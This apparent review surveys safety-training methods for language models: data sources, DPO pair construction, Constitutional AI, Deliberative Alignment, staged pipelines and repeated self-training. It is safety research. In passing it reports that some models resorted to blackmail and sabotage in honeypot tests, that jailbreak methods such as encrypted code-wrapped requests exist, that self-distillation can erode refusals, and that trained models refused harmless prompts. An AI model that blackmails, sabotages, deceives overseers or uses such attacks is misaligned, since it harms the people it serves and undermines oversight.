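After STAR-1 training, the 7-billion-parameter R1 model gave harmful answers to 48% of StrongREJECT prompts in tests by Lee and colleagues, but to only 0.3% in tests by Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used STAR-1's published training code, which may explain the difference. In their tests of this model, teacher data beat the student's own fixed data on both safety and reasoning, but it also led the model to refuse 29% of harmless prompts.

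OPSA has a smaller advantage over ThinkSafe in this comparison. OPSA was safer on all three models, but it refused two to four times as many harmless prompts and reasoned slightly worse on both Qwen3 models. On Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe stopped 88% of attacks that use the model's gradients to find a harmful suffix, compared with 63% for OPSA and 83% for EOPSA.

EOPSA spent 94% less time than OPSA generating responses and 97% less time training, partly because it needed far less data. With equal data, it spent 49% less time generating responses and 28% less time training than plain on-policy self-distillation. On Qwen3-32B, EOPSA raised the share of harmful prompts handled safely from 74.0% to 99.7% with almost no loss of reasoning ability, though refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.4% to 7.4%.

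In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) replaced the short instruction with a written policy. They had a strong model, such as GPT-5.4, write harmful prompts that would violate the policy, and the student answered each prompt with and without the policy. They scored each prompt by taking the student's average log-probability per token on its default answer, without the policy, and subtracting the same average on the policy-guided answer. A high score means the policy would change the student's behaviour a lot. They kept the highest-scoring prompts and trained the student on fresh responses, using a copy of the model that could read the policy as the teacher. Qwen2.5-7B's defence rate on WildJailbreak was 88% with prompts chosen this way, compared with 74% for the same number chosen at random.

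The most useful comparison is with SFT on answers that the stronger model wrote under the same policy. Both methods made Qwen2.5-7B much safer. Attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time before training, 8.0% after SFT and 7.0% after PolicyAlign. But the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered fell from 94.4% to 81.6% with SFT and only to 88.8% with PolicyAlign. Average accuracy on three general benchmarks fell from 43.8% to 38.0% with SFT and rose slightly with PolicyAlign. In finance, SFT cut the model's score on a question-answering benchmark from 42% to 35%, while PolicyAlign left it unchanged. Wu and colleagues changed both the model that wrote the answers and the training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

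### Preference pairs that give away the answer

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that DPO works badly for safety when the chosen response in each pair comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from the student. They gave six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same supervised training, then trained each with DPO on pairs for 10,000 safety prompts, varying only where the pairs came from. GPT-4o judged how often the finished models gave fully harmful answers to 100 harmful requests. These are the averages over the six models.

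| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Student | 53.8% |
| Larger open model | Student | 54.8% |
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Student | 56.5% |
| Best of six similar-sized models | Worst of the same six | 28.3% |
| Best of eleven models, including larger ones | Worst of the same eleven | 22.2% |
| Best of the student's own | Worst of the student's own | 14.3% |

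In the last three rows, a reward model chose the best and worst responses. Training on the student's own pairs gave the lowest attack success on every model. The source of the pairs made almost no difference to scores on five general benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortcut. If every chosen response comes from GPT-4o and every rejected one from the student, the source of a response predicts its label. The student can then lower the DPO loss by moving away from its own style, without learning anything about harm. A linear classifier separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps.

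Once that happens, the student learns little more from the pairs. The quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, m, measures how far training has moved the chosen response ahead of the rejected one. The size of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(m), which is 0.5 at the start, when m is zero, but only 0.007 when m reaches 5. A student that reaches 5 on style alone gets about one seventy-fifth of the original update from that pair, even if it hasn't learned why the rejected answer was harmful.

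Wang and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut in three ways. Attack success was 51% before any changes, 49% after they matched the lengths of the two responses, 60% after they stripped out formatting and 53% after they selected pairs with equal relevance, so none of these features alone explains the problem.

The labelling rule may matter as much as the source. In the first two rows of the table, the student's answer is always the rejected one, even when it's a good refusal. The human-preferred answers are also flawed, because they come from PKU-SafeRLHF, where Kumar and colleagues found that most chosen responses were unsafe. When a reward model labelled the responses, adding GPT-4o and four larger models to the pool lowered average attack success from 28.3% to 22.2%. So a stronger model's responses can help if the labels depend on their content.

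*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the better source depends on the student, the model being trained. The study compared pairs of responses sampled from the student with pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses come from many models. The same preference model labelled both sets. The table shows how much one round of DPO changed the student's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following.

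| Student | Student's own pairs | Public pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Phi-2 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on public pairs | +12.5 | +3.0 |

Sun and colleagues propose that a weak student needs varied examples at first, because it rarely produces the answers people prefer, and benefits more from high-quality examples later. Their results with pairs sampled entirely from Llama-3-8B-Instruct fit this account. These pairs were higher in quality but less varied than the public pairs, and training on them raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points at the start and by 8.6 points after a round of training on public pairs.

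They also offer a simple test for choosing the source. For each prompt, a preference model compares two of the student's answers with two from the public set, and the source that wins more comparisons provides the training pairs. The student's answers won 62% of the time for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test correctly predicted the better source for all three. After Zephyr trained for a round on public pairs, its answers won 66% of the time, and the test was right again. After a round on its own pairs, its answers won 58% of the time, but the test was wrong because the public pairs still helped more.

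These results concern general helpfulness, and Wang and colleagues found that a source can look fine on general tests and still make a model much less safe. The two studies also built their pairs differently. The public pairs include many models among both the preferred and the rejected responses, so a response's source doesn't reveal its label, whereas it does when GPT-4o's response is always the preferred one.

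### Matching the source to the model

The choice depends largely on coverage, which is how likely the starting model already is to produce the responses that training aims for. A developer can estimate this roughly by giving the model a good instruction and checking how many of its answers are acceptable. If most are, the model's own responses are the better starting point. A fixed dataset is probably enough when computing time is limited, especially if training changes only a small set of added weights. Fresh responses are better suited to training all the weights, but the developer then needs to watch closely for over-refusal.

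If the student lacks only a rule, such as a new policy on financial advice, the developer can put the rule in the prompt and still let the student write the answers. If the student fails even with the rule in the prompt, as a base model might, a teacher has to supply examples. Lee and colleagues' formula is a reason to use the teacher only for harmful prompts and keep the student's own answers to harmless ones, which makes T₀ zero. The teacher's refusals should still include reasoning similar in form to the student's, given what happened when Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning.

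A stronger model can also help without writing any target responses. GPT-5.5 wrote OPSA's candidate instructions, and a strong model wrote PolicyAlign's harmful prompts. Neither kind of text was a training target, so the student didn't learn to imitate its style.

For DPO, both responses in a pair should come from the same source or the same mixed pool, with labels based on their content. If the student's own answers usually lose to the alternatives, it can train on pairs from outside sources before training on its own. Zephyr reached a win rate of 33.3% when trained on public pairs and then on its own, compared with 23.8% after two rounds on public pairs and 19.2% after two rounds on its own.

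## How are the stages of a safety training pipeline designed?

Developers split safety training into stages because the best data for a model depends partly on what it has already learned. Zephyr, for example, learned most from its own answers after a first round of training on public pairs. Each stage changes the model, and the changed model often writes or grades the data for the next stage.

### Constitutional AI

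In 2022, Constitutional AI set the pattern of a supervised stage followed by RL. Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had written the rest. The helpful model answered each prompt, criticised its answer against a principle picked at random from a list of 16, and rewrote the answer. It repeated the criticism and rewriting until each prompt had four revisions.

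The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four steps. To keep it helpful, they mixed in the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness scores from a preference model but lowered the helpfulness scores. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they rewrote an answer without criticising it first.

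In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A pretrained model read both answers alongside one of 16 principles and gave a probability that each answer was the better one. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these probabilities and on human comparisons of helpfulness. They then ran RL on the fine-tuned model, using the preference model's scores as the reward.

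*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* trained on a judge model's probabilities because these worked much better than yes-or-no verdicts. But when the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the trained model learned to give extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% fixed this. In the standard formula for preference models, a 60% probability corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, and a 99% probability to a difference of 4.6.

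The main purpose of the supervised stage was to reduce the exploration needed in the RL stage. RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and a model that nearly always complies rarely produces a good refusal. Suppose a developer samples eight answers to each prompt and a filter marks each one as acceptable or not. If the model gives an acceptable answer 1% of the time, only 8% of the groups of eight contain both kinds of answer. In the other 92%, every answer gets the same score, so group-relative RL has no signal to train on. If a supervised stage first raises the acceptance rate to 20%, 83% of the groups contain both kinds.

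In Constitutional AI, the supervised stage makes the model's answers less harmful before RL begins. Without it, the model could still have learned from RL, because a preference model can distinguish a bad answer from a worse one, but much of the training would have involved comparing harmful answers. Bai and colleagues also expected the supervised stage to shorten the RL stage. They used many principles to give RL a wider range of answers to compare. Adding principles made the revisions more varied, though it did not raise the harmlessness scores.

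Having the fine-tuned model write the pairs for the preference model probably also helped because, when RL began, the preference model was scoring the same kind of answers it had learned from. As RL changes the fine-tuned model, its answers become less like the ones in those pairs.

After the supervised stage, crowdworkers found the model less harmful than the helpful model but more harmful than a model trained by RL on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After RL on the AI labels, it was less harmful than either. These results don't show how much the supervised stage contributed, because the human-feedback models started RL from a pretrained model and so differed in both starting point and labels. Bai and colleagues had dropped a supervised step, context distillation, from their human-feedback pipeline because RL improved the model so much more.

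### Deliberative Alignment

Constitutional AI uses its principles to write and grade answers, but doesn't include them in the training examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a pipeline that teaches the model the rules themselves. The pipeline starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. For each safety prompt, the developers put the relevant part of OpenAI's policy in the system prompt and sample the model's reasoning and answer. They filter the results using a reward model that is given the policy. They then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples.

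This is context distillation, except that the target response includes reasoning that cites the policy. For the wifi request, the reasoning might be that the policy forbids help with breaking into a network but allows general security advice, so the model should decline and suggest asking the neighbour. OpenAI's examples therefore show how to apply a rule, whereas the examples used to train Qwen3 models under their own guideline show only the results of applying it.

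In the second stage, the model answers safety prompts without the policy in its context, and RL trains it to use its reasoning more effectively. The same reward model scores the answers in both stages, so both train the model toward the same standard. However, if the reward model applies the policy incorrectly, both stages will reinforce the same mistake.

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues studied what each stage contributes. They found that supervised training on the reasoning gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and that RL then refines this reasoning.

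*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) reports results for a similar design in models that handle images as well as text. SFT teaches the model to check its answer against a policy and revise it, and RL then improves this skill. The starting model responded safely 43.9% of the time, averaged over three jailbreak attacks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). RL alone raised this to 81.6%, SFT alone to 90.2%, and both together to nearly 100%. On one of the attacks, the figures were 59.5% for RL alone, 90.5% for SFT alone and 97.0% for both. This fits the argument about exploration if RL alone did poorly on that attack because the starting model rarely produced a good answer to reinforce.

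Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can account for nearly all of a model's measured safety. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions of the same pretrained models that had been given only Gemini's supervised training. Their scores were very similar on several sets of safety tests. The result suggests that SFT is a good place to intervene in Gemini's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about what RL can add when its main purpose is safety.

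Many open pipelines for reasoning models stop after the supervised stage. *Beyond SFT* (2025) includes STAR-1 and SafeChain among these. *STAR-1* follows the first half of OpenAI's approach on a small scale, using examples of reasoning based on written policies. In its own tests, safety improved by an average of 40% and reasoning performance fell by 1.1%, but Liu and colleagues found that STAR-1 also raised over-refusal.

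Neither stage completely replaces what the model learned before. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) argues that unsafe behaviour in models trained this way comes from the base model.

OpenAI has since changed the goal of its safety training. It trained o3 to refuse requests that appear malicious. It trained GPT-5 to keep its answers safe, so the model can respond to a borderline request in general terms and leave out the dangerous details. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) tests this change on two models with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other training data. It also compares o3 with GPT-5, but those differ in many other ways. Comparing two models matched like the first pair would also be the cleanest way to test a change in the order of stages.

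### Anthropic's order

By May 2026, Anthropic was training Claude's character and safety in three stages. The model trained first on documents about its intended character, then on supervised conversations, and finally with RL in varied environments. Kutasov and colleagues arrived at this order by asking why Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in the honeypot tests.

The researchers concluded that Claude's safety training had a gap because nearly all of it was ordinary chat without tools. When Claude had tools and faced a dilemma, it seems to have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters in its pretraining data. In a test that supports this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research much less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

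The first stage uses the model-written texts about the constitution and the stories about well-behaved AI to change how the base model predicts an AI will behave. In one set of experiments, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour in honeypot tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the document format mattered. They turned each document into a conversation, with a user's question and an answer containing the same information, and trained separate models on each version. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a conversation may also teach them that the assistant tends to invent facts about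 itself.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations, such as the difficult-advice data with Claude's rewritten answers. Anthropic ran most of its experiments with SFT because it could try many versions of a dataset quickly. It has also used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with similar results.

The RL environments originally consisted mostly of a harmful request or jailbreak attempt, with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues left the requests unchanged but added tool definitions and more complex system prompts, some of which described a situation where helping might be acceptable. Mixing in the modified environments made honeypot scores improve slightly but noticeably faster during RL. The tools were never useful for the request, so the benefit probably came from seeing harmful requests in more kinds of setting.

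The following table compares the three pipelines.

| Stage | Starts from | Who writes the data | Who selects | Training | What passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, first | Pretrained model | Helpful model, revising its own answers | Nobody; all four revisions count | SFT | The starting model for RL, which also writes the answer pairs |
| Constitutional AI, second | Fine-tuned model | The model in training | Preference model trained on AI and human verdicts | RL | Finished assistant |
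| Deliberative Alignment, first | Helpful reasoning model | The same model, with the policy in view | Reward model that can read the policy | SFT on reasoning and answers | A model that recalls the policy |
| Deliberative Alignment, second | Fine-tuned model | The model in training | The same reward model | RL | Finished model |
| Anthropic, first | Base model | Language models | Researchers, who choose the mix of documents | Ordinary text prediction | A base model with different expectations of AI |
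| Anthropic, second | That base model | Claude, often with added instructions | A judge or a rewriting step | SFT | An assistant ready for RL |
| Anthropic, third | Fine-tuned model | The model in training | Each environment's reward | RL | Finished model |

### Starting during pretraining

Safety training can begin as early as pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Each model saw only safe text until its safety data was introduced. The safety data included examples of refusals and harmful web pages that a Llama model had rewritten to explain the risks.

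With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, the models that started at 0% or 20% were the safest. Starting at 20% was therefore among the best choices at every check. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, so removing harmful material does not teach a model how to respond to it.

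Introducing safety data early didn't harm the models' other abilities. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when safety data was included from the start of training and 35.6% when it was added 60% of the way through. Models that received safety data earlier also answered more harmless requests. But a later start also means less safety data in total, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

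### Easy pairs first

A developer can also order the examples within a single training method. In curriculum learning, a model trains on easy examples before hard ones. Kumar and colleagues applied this to DPO with a method called Staged-Competence, in which the model's current behaviour determines which examples count as hard. The pairs came from the public datasets whose labels they had audited and filtered, so the model's behaviour affected only the order of the examples and the model did not write its own target responses.

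To score a pair, the model first writes one answer to the prompt, ŷ. A small text encoder, e, then converts this answer, the safe response y⁺ and the unsafe response y⁻ into vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are, and the preference alignment margin is

m = cos(e(ŷ), e(y⁺)) − cos(e(ŷ), e(y⁻)).

Suppose the model answers the wifi request with cracking steps. Its answer might have a similarity of 0.40 to the safe response, which declines, and 0.85 to the unsafe one, which names a password-cracking app. The margin is 0.40 − 0.85 = −0.45, so this is a hard pair. If the model declines to write a threatening letter, its answer might have a similarity of 0.80 to the safe response and 0.50 to the unsafe one. That margin is +0.30, so this pair comes earlier in training.

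The margin is a rough measure of difficulty. It uses one sampled answer, so if the model refuses a request half the time, the pair may end up near either end of the order by chance. Before training, the models gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the test prompts. If they behaved similarly on the training prompts, many margins reflect how closely a harmful answer resembles two other texts rather than whether the model refused.

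Kumar and colleagues sorted roughly 7,400 training pairs from the highest margin to the lowest and divided them into three equal buckets. Training had one stage for each bucket, from easy to hard. Within a stage, each batch came from a growing pool that started with the easiest 1% of the bucket. With s as the completed fraction of the stage and c₀ set to 0.01, the pool contained the easiest

c = √((1 − c₀²)s + c₀²)

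of the bucket. A quarter of the way through the stage, this was half the bucket, and halfway through it was 71%. At the start of the next stage, the pool shrank to the easiest 1% of the new bucket and began growing again.

Because the pool starts with easy pairs and grows, the method also trains on those pairs more often. If each batch is a uniform sample from the pool, a pair that sits a fraction d of the way through its bucket appears about 2(1 − d) times as often as the average pair. The easiest tenth of each bucket then gets 19% of the training, and the hardest tenth gets 1%.

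The model trained in each stage became both the starting point and the reference model for the next. Updating the reference model strengthens later updates. Suppose the first stage has raised the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss to 3 for some pair in the second bucket. With the original reference model, the update from that pair would be scaled by 1 − σ(3), or about 0.05. Replacing the reference model resets the quantity to zero and raises the factor to 0.5.

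Replacing the reference also weakens the pull towards the original model, because the third-stage loss measures only how far the model has moved since the second stage. This may be why five passes through the data per stage slightly reduced the quality of answers from Yi-1.5-9B, one of the three models tested. Kumar and colleagues used four passes for that model.

### Ordering and reference updates

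The three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families, had 8 to 9 billion parameters. On three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, Staged-Competence lowered the average rate of harmful responses from 23.5% under standard DPO to 9.9%. The average success rate of five kinds of attack fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. These figures are averages over three training runs for each model. The rate of harmful responses to the three sets of requests fell by 24.8 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and by about 8 points for each of the other two models.

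Kumar and colleagues also trained the same models with three simpler curricula. One of these, Curri-DPO, is an earlier method that updates the reference model between buckets but shuffles the pairs within each bucket. The table shows averages over the three models for the harmful requests and two of the attacks.

| Method | Updates the reference | Order of pairs | Harmful responses | Prefilling attack | Suffix attack |
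|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | No | Random | 23.5% | 45.3% | 23.9% |
| Sequential | No | Fixed, easy to hard | 19.3% | 40.8% | 18.9% |
| Sqrt-Competence | No | One growing pool | 13.9% | 33.2% | 14.6% |
| Curri-DPO | Yes | Three buckets, shuffled within each | 19.1% | 34.9% | 19.4% |
| Staged-Competence | Yes | Three buckets, growing pool in each | 9.9% | 22.6% | 8.8% |

The growing pool seems to matter most, since it achieved about 70% of the full reduction in harmful responses by itself. Updating the reference between shuffled buckets helped about as much as a fixed easy-to-hard order with no updates. The combination worked best, especially against prefilling. Kumar and colleagues found that it also made harmful text much less likely well beyond the first few tokens, which would help the model recover from an opening written by the attacker.

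The ablations don't isolate the effect of the reference updates, because both methods that use them also go from easy buckets to hard ones. They don't include a run with three random buckets and a reference update after each. They also don't fully isolate the effect of order, because the growing pool gives easy pairs more training. Repeating the easy pairs just as often but shuffling them throughout training would show how much the order matters.

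The method reduced harmful responses by about three quarters, both on types of harm that were rare in the training data (from 29.7% to 7.5%) and on common ones (from 16.5% to 4.4%). Kumar and colleagues say it helped most with the rare types, where the drop was larger in percentage points.

Data quality can matter more than data order. On a different, noisier set of about 45,000 pairs, Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses 72.2% of the time after standard DPO and 65.6% after Staged-Competence, compared with 22.2% after standard DPO on the smaller, filtered dataset. Ordering the noisy data helped Qwen3-8B much more, reducing its rate of harmful responses from 58.5% to 23.2%. The noisy-data results come from single runs.

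The experiments trained only adapters (small sets of added weights). Full fine-tuning might overwrite what the early stages taught. The main tests all started from models whose built-in refusals had been removed. With the ordinary versions of the same models, standard DPO already left few harmful responses, and the largest improvement on any test was from 6.7% to 3.8%. A developer whose model already has safety training may therefore gain little on tests of this kind. In single runs on Qwen3, the advantage over standard DPO grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion, but Kumar and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion.

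### Checks between stages

Each stage inherits the faults of the one before, so developers need to test the model between stages as well as at the end. The most direct check is to measure the acceptance rate for each group of prompts. A supervised stage might have these effects on the easy, middle and hard groups in the earlier example.

| Group | Acceptance before SFT | Acceptance after SFT | Mixed groups of eight in RL |
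|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 99% | 8% |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 98% |
| Hard | 1% | 1% | 8% |

The average acceptance rate rises from 37% to 53%, but the hard group hasn't improved at all. If the developer moved on to RL with a pass-or-fail score, nearly all the learning would come from the middle group. It would be better to add revised answers for the hard prompts to the supervised data first. The developer should measure acceptance on prompts that weren't in the training set, because the model may have memorised its answers to the training prompts.

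Over-refusal needs a separate check, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts. Sam and colleagues had a judge sort answers to ordinary requests into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. These categories reveal partial refusals that a yes-or-no test might miss. The check should also include harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On XSTest, Staged-Competence kept refusals of such prompts at about 1% or less.

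RL can make a model worse if it runs for too long, so it helps to test several checkpoints within the stage. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained models became too harsh or added stock phrases to most of their answers to harmful prompts, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A preference model that favours such phrases would keep scoring these answers highly, but people reading a sample would quickly notice the repetition.

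Small losses of ability can also build up across stages. Staged-Competence lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points compared with standard DPO. A developer might accept a 3% loss at one stage, but three such losses would reduce the score by almost 9%. Developers can see the total loss by comparing each checkpoint with the original model as well as with the previous checkpoint.

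Some tests have to differ from the training data. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, Staged-Competence ranked the safe response above the unsafe one 88% of the time, compared with 86% for standard DPO. A developer who looked only at these results would have missed the much larger difference on unfamiliar requests. Training on near copies of a test also makes it less informative, so Kutasov and colleagues keep some tests out of the training process and use them to compare possible fixes before applying one to a large training run.

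The same tests are worth repeating after stages unrelated to safety, as Sam and colleagues did after fine-tuning on mathematics. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, o3 and o4-mini learned to avoid covert actions such as lying or hiding rule violations, but later training for other abilities undid some of the improvement.

Detecting rare failures requires many test prompts. If a model fails on none of 30 prompts, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 prompts without a failure, and a developer who wants this assurance for every type of harm needs that many for each.

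## Does repeating the process keep making the model safer?

A developer who has trained a model on a selection of its own answers can sample from the new model and train again. The developer hopes that the safer model will write better examples, which will make the next model even safer.

Filtering alone gives little reason to expect repeated rounds to keep making the model safer. If the first round worked perfectly, the model would now give only its old accepted answers, in their old proportions. Every new sample would pass the filter, and the second dataset would have the same distribution as the first. A second round can still help if training on some prompts improves the model's answers to others. In the earlier example with 1,000 hard prompts, eight samples per prompt at an acceptance rate of 1% produced an acceptable answer for only 77 prompts. If training on the other prompts raised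 that rate to 5%, the next eight samples would produce one for about 337.

Repetition can also make a model worse. The judge that preferred harmful steps with a warning attached raised the share of faulty data from 10% to 34% in three rounds. Even a perfect filter doesn't stop answers from becoming less varied. A style of refusal that makes up 1% of a model's answers will be missing from a set of 100 samples 37% of the time, and a model trained on that set is less likely to use it again.

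### STAR-S

The main evidence that repetition can help safety comes from *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trained two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models using 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 1,000 general instructions. Each round had five steps.

1. They gave the model the prompt along with five safety rules based on OpenAI's policies and five general rules about being helpful.
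2. They usually started the model's reasoning for it with a flawed passage, which the original model had written for the same prompt without the rules. The model had to notice the mistake and recover.
3. If the model still failed to refuse a harmful request, they added a hint. It told the model that the request was harmful, that it must refuse, and that the earlier reasoning might contain errors.
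4. WildGuard removed harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused.
5. They fine-tuned the original model on the remaining reasoning and answers. The flawed openings stayed in the context but didn't count towards the loss, so training taught the model to recover from them without teaching it to write them.

The fine-tuned model then generated the data for the next round, using the same prompts and rules. Its new answers to the safety prompts replaced the old ones, but the first-round answers to general instructions stayed in the training set.

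Two rounds raised DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B's average safety score across six kinds of jailbreak from 21.88 to 93.56, measured without the rules in the prompt. The score is the percentage of responses rated harmless by MD-Judge, a different classifier from the one that filtered the data. The original model scored 84.42 with the rules in its prompt, and one pass of context distillation with the same rules reached 81.11.

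Wu and colleagues also had three larger models write the training data under the same rules and filter. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B averaged 87.37 when trained on data from Kimi-K2-Thinking, 88.70 with data from GLM-4.5 and 92.94 with data from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The last score is within a point of the STAR-S result. The scores for Qwen3-14B on each kind of attack are below.

| Attack | Before | One pass, own data | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp data | STAR-S, two rounds |
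|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 6.4 | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.8 |
| CodeChameleon | 3.8 | 66.0 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| Salad-Attack | 26.2 | 78.8 | 94.2 | 93.6 |
| ReNeLLM | 26.2 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| DeepInception | 19.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 43.4 | 96.3 | 92.6 | 98.4 |

Most of the advantage over a single pass comes from better resistance to two attacks, especially CodeChameleon, which hides an encrypted harmful request inside a coding task. Qwen3-14B refused 14.1% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests after STAR-S and 14.0% after one pass, so the improvement didn't come from a general increase in refusals. Both figures are well above the 6.0% before training.

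Repetition does not account for all of the 12-point gap on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, because the single pass also lacked the flawed openings and the hints. The ablations are better evidence, since scores rose from round to round with the full method and also when the hints or the flawed openings were removed. But Wu and colleagues ran only three rounds and took their main results from the second. They kept the number low because of model collapse, in which a model that keeps training on its own output loses variety and eventually quality.

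### Fresh examples and longer runs

*Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024), an earlier paper, did report a decline. Llama 2 7B answered questions after reading 16 written principles and a few example conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the questions and answers alone, without filtering them. Each later round repeated both steps on the model from the previous round, using new questions.

At first, every prompt contained the same five examples. After three rounds, 60.4% of the model's answers resembled "As an AI language model, I do not have the ability to", although only two of the five examples did. The researchers then wrote a pool of 48 examples and drew four at random for each batch, which reduced the share of stock answers to 23.4%. Refusals also made up a much smaller share of the new pool and were more informative, so variety may explain only part of the improvement. In a loop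 like this, the examples are the main source of new information about how to answer, and the model seems to copy whatever they repeat.

With the larger pool, performance improved for three to five rounds and then dropped. The decline was clearer when the model had to write answers than when it chose between given options. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, accuracy was 40.8% after one round, 45.5% after five and 44.8% after seven. On the multiple-choice questions about harmlessness, accuracy was 62.1% after one or three rounds and 58.6% after five or seven. Sorting the training questions from easy to hard raised the five-round figure to 67.2%. The harmlessness test is small, so its differences come from only a few questions.

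According to the researchers, self-training makes a model more certain of its most likely outputs. This can help it pick the right option, but it also makes written answers shorter and less informative. They therefore suggest monitoring the probability of the token that ends an answer. In one check, that probability jumped from 8.4% to 28.6% during the fifth of seven rounds, which was a signal to stop.

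### When repetition removes safety training

Without a filter, repetition can undo a model's safety training even if none of the added text is harmful. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) used 20 harmful prompts that the models initially refused or answered safely. At each step, the current model saw one prompt with a short cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Training then made the model's behaviour without the cue more like its behaviour with the cue.

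With "Excellent" as the cue, compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions, rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3-14B. These models wrote their training responses with the cue present. When they wrote them without it, compliance rose to between 47% and 57%. Adding either cue to the original models' prompts had not made them more compliant, so testing the cue this way before training would not have revealed the danger.

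The method resembles OPSA, but OPSA takes its targets from a frozen copy of the original model. Perfect training would therefore end at the original model's behaviour under the cue, which was no less safe than before. This method's targets move after every update, so small changes can build on each other. The instruction also matters, since compliance fell or stayed about the same when the cue was "Do not help with my request".

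These results come from a more extreme loop than STAR-S. Abdel Sadek and colleagues updated the model after every response, which meant far more rounds, and they reported results from the point in training when the model was most harmful. A harm filter would probably have rejected many of the later responses. In another experiment, they trained only on harmless prompts, which they selected by estimating which ones would push the model towards harmful answers. A filter would have had little to reject there, yet compliance still reached 83% for Qwen3-14B. Randomly chosen harmless prompts had no such effect.

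Self-training for other abilities can also weaken refusals. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models from three families refused 96–99% of harmful requests at first and about 70–75% after 500 steps of training themselves to reason better. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a similar decline, which was worse after SFT on the model's self-generated problems and solutions (52.25% of responses were safe) than after RL (63.5%). A filter that checks only whether answers are correct doesn't prevent this.

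### More reliable answers or new ones?

Even when scores keep rising, a model may only be giving good answers more often that it could already give occasionally. Researchers distinguish this from new ability by using pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability q on each try,

pass@K = 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ,

and researchers average this over the problems in a test.

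Consider a model that solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@8 is 34% and its pass@64 is 96%. Suppose training raises its success rate to 50% on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other. Its average pass@8 rises to 50%, but its pass@64 falls to 50%, because extra attempts no longer help with the second problem.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found this pattern in a task where a program could check every answer exactly. Qwen3-4B had to work out a short text-editing program from two examples of its input and output. In each of two rounds, Strozzi trained the model on programs that its previous version had written and that passed the check. The table shows the average gain in pass@8 over four independent runs.

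| Tasks | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +7.2 points | +1.9 points |
| Hard | +5.1 points | +2.8 points |

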